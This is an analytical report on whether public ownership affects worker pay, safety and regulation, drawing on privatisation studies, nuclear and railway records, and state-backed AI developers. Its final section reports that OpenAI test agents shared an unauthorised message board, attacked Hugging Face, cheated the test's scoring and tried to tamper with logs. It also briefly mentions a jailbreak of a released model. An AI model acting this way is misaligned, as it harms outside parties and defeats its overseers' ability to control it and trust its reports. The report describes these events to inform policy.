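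Because connected companies might do more dangerous work, Fisman and Wang also compared each company's death rate before and after a connected executive arrived or left. The rate was still two to three times as high with a connected executive. Controlling for the state's ownership share did not change the result, so state ownership does not explain the effect of connections, though this does not show that state ownership was harmless.

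Inspectors seem to have been lenient with connected companies. In years without a fatal accident, connected companies had fewer reported safety violations than others, but this difference disappeared in years with one. After some provinces made officials' promotions depend on meeting safety targets, death rates fell, mainly at connected companies. Provinces chose when to adopt these rules, so other local changes may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that inspectors' incentives matter a great deal.

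A state-owned AI developer would have about the closest ties to government that a company can have. Inspectors cannot fine a federal agency or federal corporation, and the Chinese evidence suggests that this could put the electricians and technicians in the developer's data centres at greater risk, unless someone else had a strong reason to protect them.

State and local government workers in the United States also had higher recorded rates of injury and illness than private-sector workers in the late 2010s, at about 4.8 cases a year per 100 full-time workers against 2.8, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These rates do not control for the type of work. Governments employ most police officers and firefighters, while private companies employ most office workers in banking and software. The figures are therefore very weak evidence of what would happen to an engineer whose employer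 changed ownership.

Studies of private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, come closer to isolating the effect of a change of owner. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of US companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Before the buyouts, the acquired workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. After the buyouts, that rate fell by 11 to 15 per cent relative to the comparison group. Inspectors also found fewer violations, which makes it less likely that the new owners were just hiding injuries.

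Cohn and colleagues interviewed managers, who attributed much of the improvement to closer monitoring. The improvement was larger at companies that had been under more pressure to report good short-term results. An earlier draft of the study (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018) found no improvement at companies that were already private before the buyout.

This partly supports the idea that a patient owner makes work safer, and a government could also free a developer from the stock market's demands. But private equity firms make money when injuries fall, because injuries disrupt production and violations bring fines. A politician might gain less from safer work, and could replace pressure from investors with pressure from voters. The study also concerns companies leaving the stock market, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to join it in 2026. If short-term pressure does cause injuries,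 their data centres might become more dangerous after a listing, even if a government owns shares.

Employees can also own companies. Rutgers (2024) linked employee share ownership plans to lower injury rates. The effect was about as large as a union's, but safer companies may be more likely to adopt such plans.

### Would nationalisation reverse these effects?

The wage studies offer little guidance on small government stakes. Arnold counted a sale as privatisation only if the state gave up control. The Brazilian government owned 21 per cent of Telebrás before its sale but held more than half of the votes. The state had also held a majority in the companies in the Swedish study. A non-voting 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be unlike any of these holdings. Bernie Sanders's proposed half stake might come close if it gave the government effective control.

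Even with full control, nationalisation might not have the opposite effects to privatisation. Brazilian state companies had developed their generous pay over decades, through union pressure and political favours, whereas a newly nationalised developer would start with the pay it had as a private company. In Arnold's formula, the government would raise wages only if it valued the jobs for their own sake (a higher τ) or gave workers more bargaining power (a higher γ).

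The US government might do neither. The limits on federal employees' strikes and bargaining could lower γ. Politicians would also gain few votes by protecting an AI laboratory's researchers, a small and well-paid group with far less political power than the British miners had.

The British government took over the coal mines in January 1947, and miners won a five-day week that May. But from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, as Britain switched to oil, the state-owned industry cut its workforce from about 700,000 to fewer than 300,000. State ownership helped miners negotiate better conditions and may have slowed the job losses, but it could not preserve demand for coal. A publicly owned AI developer would face the same problem if its models fell behind those of its competitors.

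The reasons for a takeover would matter too. Governments choose which companies to sell, and researchers try to correct for this by finding similar companies that were not sold. If OpenAI ran out of money and the US government nationalised it, as Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders propose, some layoffs would probably follow under any owner. A fair comparison would use a bankrupt private laboratory, not OpenAI in a good year. By that comparison, a rescue might save jobs even if it cut pay.

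A true reversal would also mean losses for other people. In Sweden, even the lowest estimate of the productivity gains exceeded the workers' losses, so undoing such a privatisation might reduce the company's productivity by $2 to $6 for every $1 workers gained. That ratio comes from ordinary companies, where more output is usually good. This may not be true of AI companies.

### Researchers and data workers

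In these studies, state ownership seems to favour workers with less education, who have little in common with AI researchers. In Brazil, the state paid no premium to graduates. In Portugal, highly educated workers gained most from privatisation, and in Sweden people with degrees lost less than others. AI researchers would therefore probably lose pay if the government took over their employer.

The formula supports the same conclusion. If a rival offers a researcher $1 million, v is close to $1 million, and no owner can pay much less and expect the researcher to stay for the money. A government corporation might match the offer, but an agency limited to the general civil-service scale could not pay even a fifth of it. Some researchers might accept the lower pay for the work or for job security, but the privatisation studies cannot show how many, because none of them involves a pay cut of 80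 per cent.

A pay cap at every leading American laboratory could also reduce pay at smaller AI companies, because researchers would have fewer well-paid alternatives. Losses spread in the same way in Brazil. However, AI researchers can also move abroad or into finance, which would limit the fall in pay. If the cap applied to only one laboratory, rivals would compete for the people who left.

Technicians and guards in data centres are more like the workers in the Brazilian study. They could gain from a state owner that wanted to be seen as a good employer, provided it employed them directly rather than through contractors.

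The most likely effect on data workers is no change. The studies follow employees of the company that changed hands, not its suppliers' staff. In the formula, r would be the supplier's revenue per worker, so a takeover that left the supplier's contract unchanged would not change any of the formula's terms.

The indirect effect Arnold found would not help much either. It worked because Brazilians could move between state companies and private ones. A Kenyan data worker has little chance of getting a staff job at OpenAI, so higher pay for OpenAI's staff would not force the supplier that employs the data worker to pay more.

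Company statistics can also leave out outsourced workers. Chinese construction companies did not have to include deaths on their sites in their corporate reports, because most builders worked on contract, so Fisman and Wang had to get the numbers from a government ministry. A state-owned AI developer could likewise report excellent pay and very few injuries if another company employed the people who review violent content for it.

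## Have state-owned operators been safer than private ones?

Few researchers have directly compared the safety of state-owned and private operators. Egan and colleagues searched for studies of how privatisation had affected health and safety in OECD countries since 1945. Only 11 of 13,532 candidates met their standards, according to the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010). Egan and colleagues found no robust evidence that privatisation led to more injuries among staff or customers, though the strongest study found more stress-related illness among staff after a privatisation that cut jobs.

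Indirect evidence also comes from research on whether operators became more dangerous when their owners had more to gain from cutting costs, and on whether governments enforce safety rules against organisations they own.

### Nuclear reactors with new owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, so they gained little by cutting costs. The new owners could keep what they saved, and critics feared they would skimp on safety.

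Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept. After the sales, the reactors with new owners had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. Safety improved even though the reactors were producing more electricity, which gave them more chances to malfunction.

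Most of the sellers were private companies, so this was not a test of state ownership. One exception was the New York Power Authority, a state agency that sold two reactors in 2000. The sales mainly changed how much an accident cost the owner. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour after running costs, each idle day costs its owner $720,000. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers loses much less. Hausman thinks the new owners improved maintenance and management for this reason.

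The improvement may have been small. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply the same year. Neither side found that the sales had made reactors less safe.

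Hausman warns that meltdowns are too rare for her measures to capture their risk. She also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut a plant down, and that it may not hold for plants about to close, because their owners have little reason to pay for repairs.

America's private railways had a similar problem in the 1960s. The OECD cites research by Ian Savage, who found that railways in financial trouble spent less on their track while running heavier wagons, and that derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. An AI developer running out of money might also cut back on safety. Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders's plan to nationalise laboratories only when they are failing would leave them in private hands during the period when their owners were most tempted to skimp on safety.

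AI developers lose money when their services stop working, so they have a good reason to prevent crashes. But a model that helps a customer plan a poisoning can keep earning money unless someone makes the developer withdraw it. The reactor sales suggest that profit-seeking owners take care to avoid failures that interrupt revenue, but they are much weaker evidence about harms that leave revenue unaffected.

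### British railways before and after privatisation

The British government split its national railway, British Rail, into about 100 organisations and privatised them from 1994. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, asked whether there would have been fewer accidents if British Rail had survived. Accident rates had been falling for decades, so he extended the trends from before privatisation to 2003 and compared them with what happened.

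| Type of accident | Yearly change in rate under British Rail | Expected after privatisation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as someone struck by a train | −3.6% | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 |

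Every type of accident was rarer than the trend predicted. For accidents to individuals and significant train accidents, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But train collisions and derailments killed 59 people, compared with the roughly 40 Evans expected. The 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, accounts for the whole excess.

The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that Ladbroke Grove and the derailment at Hatfield a year later would not have happened under British Rail. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, knew that the rail at Hatfield was cracked but had not replaced it. Evans considers Wolmar's argument plausible, but points out that British Rail might have had other accidents instead, which we cannot identify because they did not happen.

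The government also strengthened safety regulation as it privatised the railway. The Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s, 70 by 1994 and 200 by 2006. Before privatisation, several countries had little or no outside regulation of railway safety because they expected state railways to regulate themselves. Evans's results therefore show that a privatised railway with many more inspectors was at least as safe as its predecessor, but not how safe British Rail would have been if it had stayed public and faced the same inspectors.

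Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track from the private company Railtrack in 2002, while private companies continued to run most of the trains. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* records no fatal train accident between 2007 and 2020.

Evans also studied Japan, which broke up and privatised its national railway in 1987. The accident rate had been falling by 5 per cent a year, and after privatisation it was slightly lower than that trend predicted, though the difference could have been chance. But a count of accidents gives a disaster the same weight as a minor derailment. In 2005 a train run by JR West, one of the privatised companies, derailed at Amagasaki and killed 107 people. JR West punished drivers for mistakes and delays with humiliating retraining, and investigators thought the driver's fear of this punishment might have distracted him. Harsh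 treatment of staff can therefore endanger the public even when a company's overall accident rate is good.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Stronger profit incentives seem to have led to more deaths in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. It follows 4.2 million patients who came for short stays, usually after hospital treatment, and counts deaths during the stay and the next 90 days.

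In a simple comparison, private equity ownership appeared to raise the death rate by about 2 per cent. But the homes also began to take healthier patients after the buyouts, which hid some of the damage. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so living close to one owned by a private equity firm makes them more likely to go there, but should not make them any sicker. This let the researchers separate the effect of the home from the effect of its choice of patients.

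By this method, private equity ownership raised the death rate by 11 per cent. The study's figures imply that about 15 per cent of patients died within the period, so the increase is 16 or 17 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

Staffing probably explains some of the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who wash patients, help them move and keep them company, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient after a buyout. The homes hired more registered nurses, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. Most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients. Interest payments more than tripled, because private equity firms borrow heavily to buy companies.

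In the research by Cohn and colleagues described earlier, private equity firms reduced employee injuries. This result is compatible with the nursing home result if owners respond to costs. An injured employee disrupts production, while a patient who dies a few weeks early may cost a nursing home very little, because the government provides three-quarters of the average home's revenue and patients rarely choose a home by its published quality rating.

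The study compares private owners with other private owners, so it cannot show that a publicly owned home would have done better. Other research on private equity is also more favourable. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that care got worse, and homes owned by private equity firms did as well as or better than other homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, the first study's result fits the theory that strong incentives are dangerous where customers cannot judge quality, and the people an AI model harms may not be its customers.

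### Does a government police what it owns?

A public owner may have less reason to cut corners for profit, but it may also have less to fear from regulators. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), Konisky and Teodoro tested this with official records on 3,102 power plants, 1,009 hospitals and 4,277 water utilities in the United States. They chose these industries because public and private operators in them do much the same work under the same environmental laws.

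| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaches the Clean Air Act in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital becomes a "high-priority" violator | About 20% more likely |
| Water utility's health violations, such as too much of a contaminant | 14% more |
| Water utility's testing and reporting violations | 29% more |
| Fine for a power plant or hospital in breach | About 20% less likely |
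| Formal enforcement against a water utility in breach | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

The differences in air pollution are modest in absolute terms. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals breached the Clean Air Act in a typical year, so a 9 per cent increase means about one more in every 100 did so. The testing and reporting violations may be the best evidence about management, because dirty source water can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility, while missed samples are the fault of staff or their managers.

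Konisky and Teodoro argue that public bodies find it harder to pay for compliance. Suppose every power plant needs a $5 million filter. A private company can raise its prices, because its competitors have to buy filters too, or it can ask a price regulator to let it recover the cost. The manager of a town-owned power plant has to persuade elected councillors to raise bills or cut other spending.

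Public bodies can also resist penalties more easily. A fine on a town's waterworks falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can hardly close the only water supply. A public body may also have allies who can change the law. After the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lost a series of legal battles over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam.

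When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private operators was no longer statistically significant, which they think is because the wider group mixes very different kinds of facility. An earlier study of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, though Konisky and Teodoro say its detailed results broadly agree with theirs. Public hospitals and utilities may also have harder jobs than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro allowed for local poverty and unemployment, but they could not measure every difference.

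Most of the public operators belonged to towns and counties. Only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal, and a federal AI laboratory would have little in common with a small-town waterworks. The laboratory might find money for safety more easily, especially if it worked for the armed forces, but it would also be even better able to resist penalties. Labour inspectors cannot fine a federal agency, and few regulators would want to shut down a laboratory that the president considered vital to national security.

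### The nuclear weapons plants

America's nuclear weapons plants show how badly a government can behave when it regulates itself in secret. The government owned the plants, and companies such as DuPont, General Electric and Rockwell ran them under contract. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission was in charge of both weapons production and safety, and the Department of Energy later took over both jobs.

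In December 1949, staff at the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment linked to detecting Soviet plutonium production. People who lived downwind learned of it in 1986, when the Department of Energy published 19,000 pages of documents. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, on suspicion of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

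State governments had trouble punishing the federal government for pollution at plants it owned. Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the state could not fine the federal government for past violations. Congress amended the hazardous waste law later that year to allow such fines.

Congress created a compensation scheme for sick weapons workers in 2000. *Department of Labor's Presentation to the National Institute for Occupational Safety* (Pond, 2026) reports that by April 2026 workers and their families had filed 372,008 claims and the government had made 155,291 payments. Several relatives can claim for one worker, and the payments covered 117,488 cases. PolicyRisk puts the total paid, including medical benefits, at more than $27 billion. In the summer of 2026, 25 years after the first claim, new claims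 were still arriving at 261 a week (Department of Labor, 2026).

These figures do not show how many people the plants made ill. The scheme pays many cancer patients without calculating their radiation dose, often because the plants did not measure or record exposure properly. Partly for this reason, the government cannot say how much harm its plants did.

The profit motive explains little of this. The government reimbursed the contractors' costs and protected them from most liability, so they had limited reason to save money at their workers' expense. Much of the pressure came from the government's demand for weapons during the Cold War. A government that nationalised AI laboratories to stay ahead of China might put similar pressure on them.

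### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its nuclear staff

TVA's nuclear power stations are also federal property, but since 1975 they have had an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can fine TVA and shut down its reactors.

TVA has repeatedly had trouble with how it treats staff who report dangers. In 1985 it shut down all five of its working reactors amid doubts about their safety. Workers at Watts Bar, a plant it was building in Tennessee, had complained that managers ignored or punished people who reported faults. An outside firm TVA hired to interview them collected thousands of concerns. TVA did not restart any reactors until 1988.

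The problem had returned by 2016, when the NRC warned TVA that control-room staff at Watts Bar did not feel free to raise safety concerns. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of $606,942, alleging that TVA had retaliated against two employees who had raised concerns. TVA contested the fine. Because TVA has no private shareholders, its electricity customers ultimately pay any fine.

Private companies have also broken nuclear safety rules and been accused of harassing staff who reported it. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, complained that its owner, Northeast Utilities, was breaking safety rules when it refuelled a reactor. He said that managers and colleagues harassed him for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $2.1 million in 1997 for safety violations at the plant.

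Serious accidents have happened under both types of owner. In March 1975 a worker at the publicly owned TVA started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled much of a reactor's emergency cooling equipment. Four years later, a reactor owned by private utilities partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's record suggests that public ownership does not stop managers from punishing staff who report problems. But its staff could complain to an outside agency that had the power to close their plant, which workers at Hanford and Rocky Flats could not do for decades.

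### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual remedy is to put different agencies in charge of production and safety. A 1954 law told the Atomic Energy Commission both to help the new nuclear power industry and to protect the public from it. *Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear risk, describes this "dual mandate". Congress abolished the commission in 1974. One new agency took over the development of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

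The reform did not cover most of the weapons plants. They went to the development agency, which continued to regulate itself, and then to the Department of Energy. Congress created an independent safety board for them in 1988, but it could only investigate and make recommendations. TVA and the weapons plants therefore had the same owner but different regulators, and TVA's problems became known much sooner. The weapons plants' work was also more secret and very different from TVA's, so regulation does not fully explain why.

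There is some evidence that closer scrutiny makes reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found fewer reportable safety events at American reactors that had gone through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence. But regulators need enough people. Rothwell writes that rapid change in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that licensing slowed in the late 1970s.

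A government can have this conflict of interest without owning a company. The US Minerals Management Service collected the government's offshore oil revenue and regulated drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Department of the Interior split up the agency. A passive stake in an AI developer would create a similar conflict if the same department collected the dividends and tested the models. The Department of Commerce, which has taken stakes in several technology companies, also runs the federal centre that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Bernie Sanders's bill would avoid this overlap by putting the shares in a fund within the Treasury.

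Separate agencies can still answer to the same president. In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed a member of the NRC and several members of TVA's board. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it harder for the head of any federal regulator to defy a president who wants a government AI laboratory to move faster. Private developers face the same regulator, but the president has less direct control over their managers.

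### Cases that test the pattern

Many of these cases suggest that an operator is safer when an outside regulator can stop its work, the public can find out what went wrong, and harm is easy to measure. The privatised railways and reactors met all three conditions, at least for ordinary accidents, while the weapons plants met almost none.

The pattern also holds for some private operators that had no effective regulator. Private companies mined much of the uranium for America's early nuclear weapons and sold it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which maintained that it had no authority over safety in the mines. Radon gas built up in badly ventilated tunnels, and many miners, including many Navajo, later died of lung cancer. In 1990, Congress agreed to compensate them.

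In 2022, during a European energy shortage, Électricité de France kept about a dozen reactors out of service to check for cracked pipes or repair them. The delay was very expensive, and the company's nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than 30 years. The company had an independent regulator. The French state also owned most of the company and could cover its losses, which may have made the decision easier. State ownership might have the same effect on an AI developer.

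Nursing homes fit this pattern less well. Inspectors visit them, the government publishes their ratings, and deaths are easy to count, yet more patients died after private equity firms took over. One reason may be that inspectors hesitate to close a home whose residents have nowhere else to go. Another may be that many patients are old and ill, so nobody can tell whether a particular person died because the home had too few staff. The increase became visible only when researchers compared millions of patients. A hazard may therefore need to be traceable to the operator as well as measurable. Harm from AI could be hard to trace to one developer if many models can give a criminal similar help.

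The public power plants and waterworks had an outside regulator and measurable pollution, but still broke the rules more often than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro argue that this was because the regulator's penalties had less effect on the public operators. If so, an independent regulator may need different tools for a state-owned AI laboratory, such as the power to stop a release or to discipline individual managers.

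Openness may also improve safety less than it seems to. Bizet (2017) found that closer monitoring by local commissions led French nuclear plants to report more events but not to take more care. An extra €2,000 a year for a commission led to about 1 per cent more reports. If reported incidents rose after a government bought an AI developer, the reason might therefore be only that staff were reporting more honestly, and a secretive laboratory with few reported incidents might be more dangerous than an open one with many.

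AI's worst hazards would be hard to measure under any owner. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when there had been no reactor accidents to learn from. According to *Book Review*, the commission's scientists imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that it would not harm the public. A regulator could demand similar proof from an AI developer, but nobody can yet calculate everything a new model might do in the way that engineers can calculate how much water it takes to cool a reactor.

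## How do AI developers under state ownership or pressure behave?

Several governments own or fund organisations that train general-purpose AI models. These developers provide the most direct evidence on public ownership, but there are few of them, and most build models far weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Governments have also pressured private developers through contracts, blacklists and minority shareholdings, which gives some idea of what a public owner might want.

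### Who owns the state-backed developers

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is a research centre within a technology council run by the Abu Dhabi government, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). G42, another Abu Dhabi developer, has both state and private owners. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, transferred two technology companies to G42 in 2020 and took a stake of undisclosed size, as Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42* reported. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a board seat. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother, so the government may have more influence than its shares alone would give.

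Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. In China, the Shanghai city government backs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the science ministry and the Beijing city government helped found the Beijing Academy of AI in 2018. Both are research institutes rather than companies. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus and released it in September 2025.

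| Developer | State's role | Safety framework | Example of a model and its parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Owner | Promised in 2024, still missing in December 2025 | Falcon H1R, 7 billion |
| G42 | Part-owner | Published February 2025 | Jais, 70 billion |
| Humain | Owner | Founded after the 2024 pledge | ALLaM, 34 billion |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Main backer | Published July 2025 | Intern-S1, 241 billion |
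| Beijing Academy of AI | Co-founder and funder | Did not sign the 2024 pledge | Emu3.5, 34 billion |
| Apertus team | Owner, through public universities | Did not sign the 2024 pledge | Apertus, 70 billion |

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and their count gives a rough idea of its size. Kimi K2, from the private Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1,000 billion. TII has been moving towards small models. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) presented the 7-billion-parameter model as a compact alternative to larger ones, and in May TII (2026) announced an image-reading model with 600 million parameters.

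Good conduct by TII or the Apertus team is weak evidence of what a government would do with a leading model. Their models cannot break into a company's computers, so neither developer has had to decide whether to release a model with that ability.

### Safety promises and test results

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would find and control severe risks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists TII and G42 among them. The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) reported that the signatories also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce its risks enough.

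*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-testing non-profit METR, shows that G42 kept its promise to publish a safety framework, while TII had not published one by December 2025. Eleven of the 18 private companies on the list had done so. Two state-backed developers are too few to show whether ownership made a difference. The list mainly covers companies that made the promise, so it can't be used to judge Humain, the Beijing Academy or the Apertus team.

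TII's policy of releasing its models openly also limits what a framework could achieve. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run a copy and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. This matters little for a small model but would matter much more for a powerful one.

G42's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, with four levels of safeguards against misuse and four against theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24 per cent, behind Anthropic with 34 and OpenAI with 33. The median was 18. Governance was G42's strongest area, and only Anthropic scored higher on it.

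This is the best independent rating of any state-backed developer, but Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write the framework, as they disclose. They also scored what developers promised, and warn that developers may not follow through. If ownership had no effect, G42 would still have had a one-in-four chance of finishing in the top three. Naver, whose largest shareholder is South Korea's state pension fund, scored only 10 per cent.

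G42 planned to set up its governance structures in the framework's first six months, by August 2025. In October, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) described a review committee that could halt a project in extreme cases. But G42 wrote that its highest oversight council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet done much. It also said it would do yearly external audits in future. The council reports to the board but gets its authority from the chief executive, who might therefore be able to overrule it.

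Shanghai AI Laboratory has published far more test results. It wrote a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or released until the risk has been reduced, while "yellow lines" give early warning. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and the ability to copy themselves to other computers. It found that none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

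All 18 models tested came from other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested another 13 for version 1.5 of the report, and again none was the laboratory's own, even though it trains the Intern models. The results show that a state laboratory can do serious safety research and publish unwelcome findings about other developers' products, but not how it would respond if its own model crossed a red line shortly before release.

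Public laboratories may be more open than private ones because they have less reason to keep their methods from competitors. The Apertus team published its training methods and data sources as well as the model. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a public university in Abu Dhabi, did much the same for a 70-billion-parameter model. It also released the tools it used for testing, according to its paper *K2* (2025). Outsiders can therefore repeat the university's tests, which they cannot fully do for models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

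Open models can still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the news site Dark Reading reported that a security researcher had got past the safeguards of K2 Think, a related model from the university and G42, within hours of its release. Researchers regularly do the same to models from private companies, so this is weak evidence about the effects of ownership.

### How the private developers score

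The most recent broad ratings cover no state-owned developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) stresses that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

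Private developers set a low standard. The highest grade any of them got for preparing for threats to humanity's survival was a D+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. A state-owned laboratory with foreign rivals could make the same excuse as Anthropic, that its competitors were not stopping.

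The grades for Chinese companies hint at how state influence affects developers. The reviewers thought the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They described leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Managers of a state-owned developer might also wait for instructions, particularly if taking precautions on their own could embarrass a minister.

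Z.ai is partly publicly owned, because funds belonging to several Chinese cities invested in it in 2025. Reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment, but they gave the same grade to Alibaba, where the state is not a major shareholder. They also found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), a joint work by Concordia AI and Z.ai staff, sets out a way to manage the risks of openly released models. This may partly answer the reviewers' complaint that Z.ai had no framework.

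### What is known about working conditions

Supporters of public AI hope it would treat workers better. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* proposed a federal AI programme that Congress could direct to deal with problems such as the underpayment of technology workers. Existing state developers publish little about pay, hours or injuries, so they provide almost no evidence on whether public AI would treat workers better.

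G42 is a partial exception. Its QudraTech programme trains Emiratis to label data and test models, often from home. In October 2025 the programme had 130 data workers, of whom 97 per cent were women, 18 per cent had a disability and 94 per cent had never worked on AI before. G42 presents this as socially responsible employment, but does not mention pay in its account of the programme. The work may well be better than reviewing violent material for a distant contractor, but these 130 citizens of a rich country are not typical of the people who label data for AI developers.

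G42 also has an anonymous hotline, run by an outside company, through which employees and business partners can report concerns about AI. That is more than the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and they recommended that each of the three create and publicise a whistleblowing policy. However, UAE law makes it a crime to publish material online that damages the state's reputation. An engineer who got no response from the hotline would take a serious risk by going to a journalist, especially if the employer was partly state-owned.

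National law seems to matter more than ownership for other labour standards too. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not allow independent trade unions, and China allows only unions that belong to the official federation, whether the employer is public or private. Staff on the Apertus project can join a union because they work in Switzerland, and so could staff at a private Swiss developer.

A government can also restrict workers' freedom without owning their employer. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a private company, could not travel abroad freely because the company held their passports. The Chinese government feared that they might reveal secrets. A government that considered a laboratory's researchers a strategic asset might do this whoever owned the laboratory, though it would be easier if the government employed them. American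 weapons laboratories already require staff with security clearances to report foreign travel.

### Two accidents in July 2026

In July 2026, a private developer and a public body each lost control of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) during a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were sharing an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents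 found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

OpenAI and METR both published findings on 26 August, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some information was still missing. OpenAI had the right to remove material from METR's report, but METR wrote that the report had lost nothing important to its conclusions except where it marked the gaps. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

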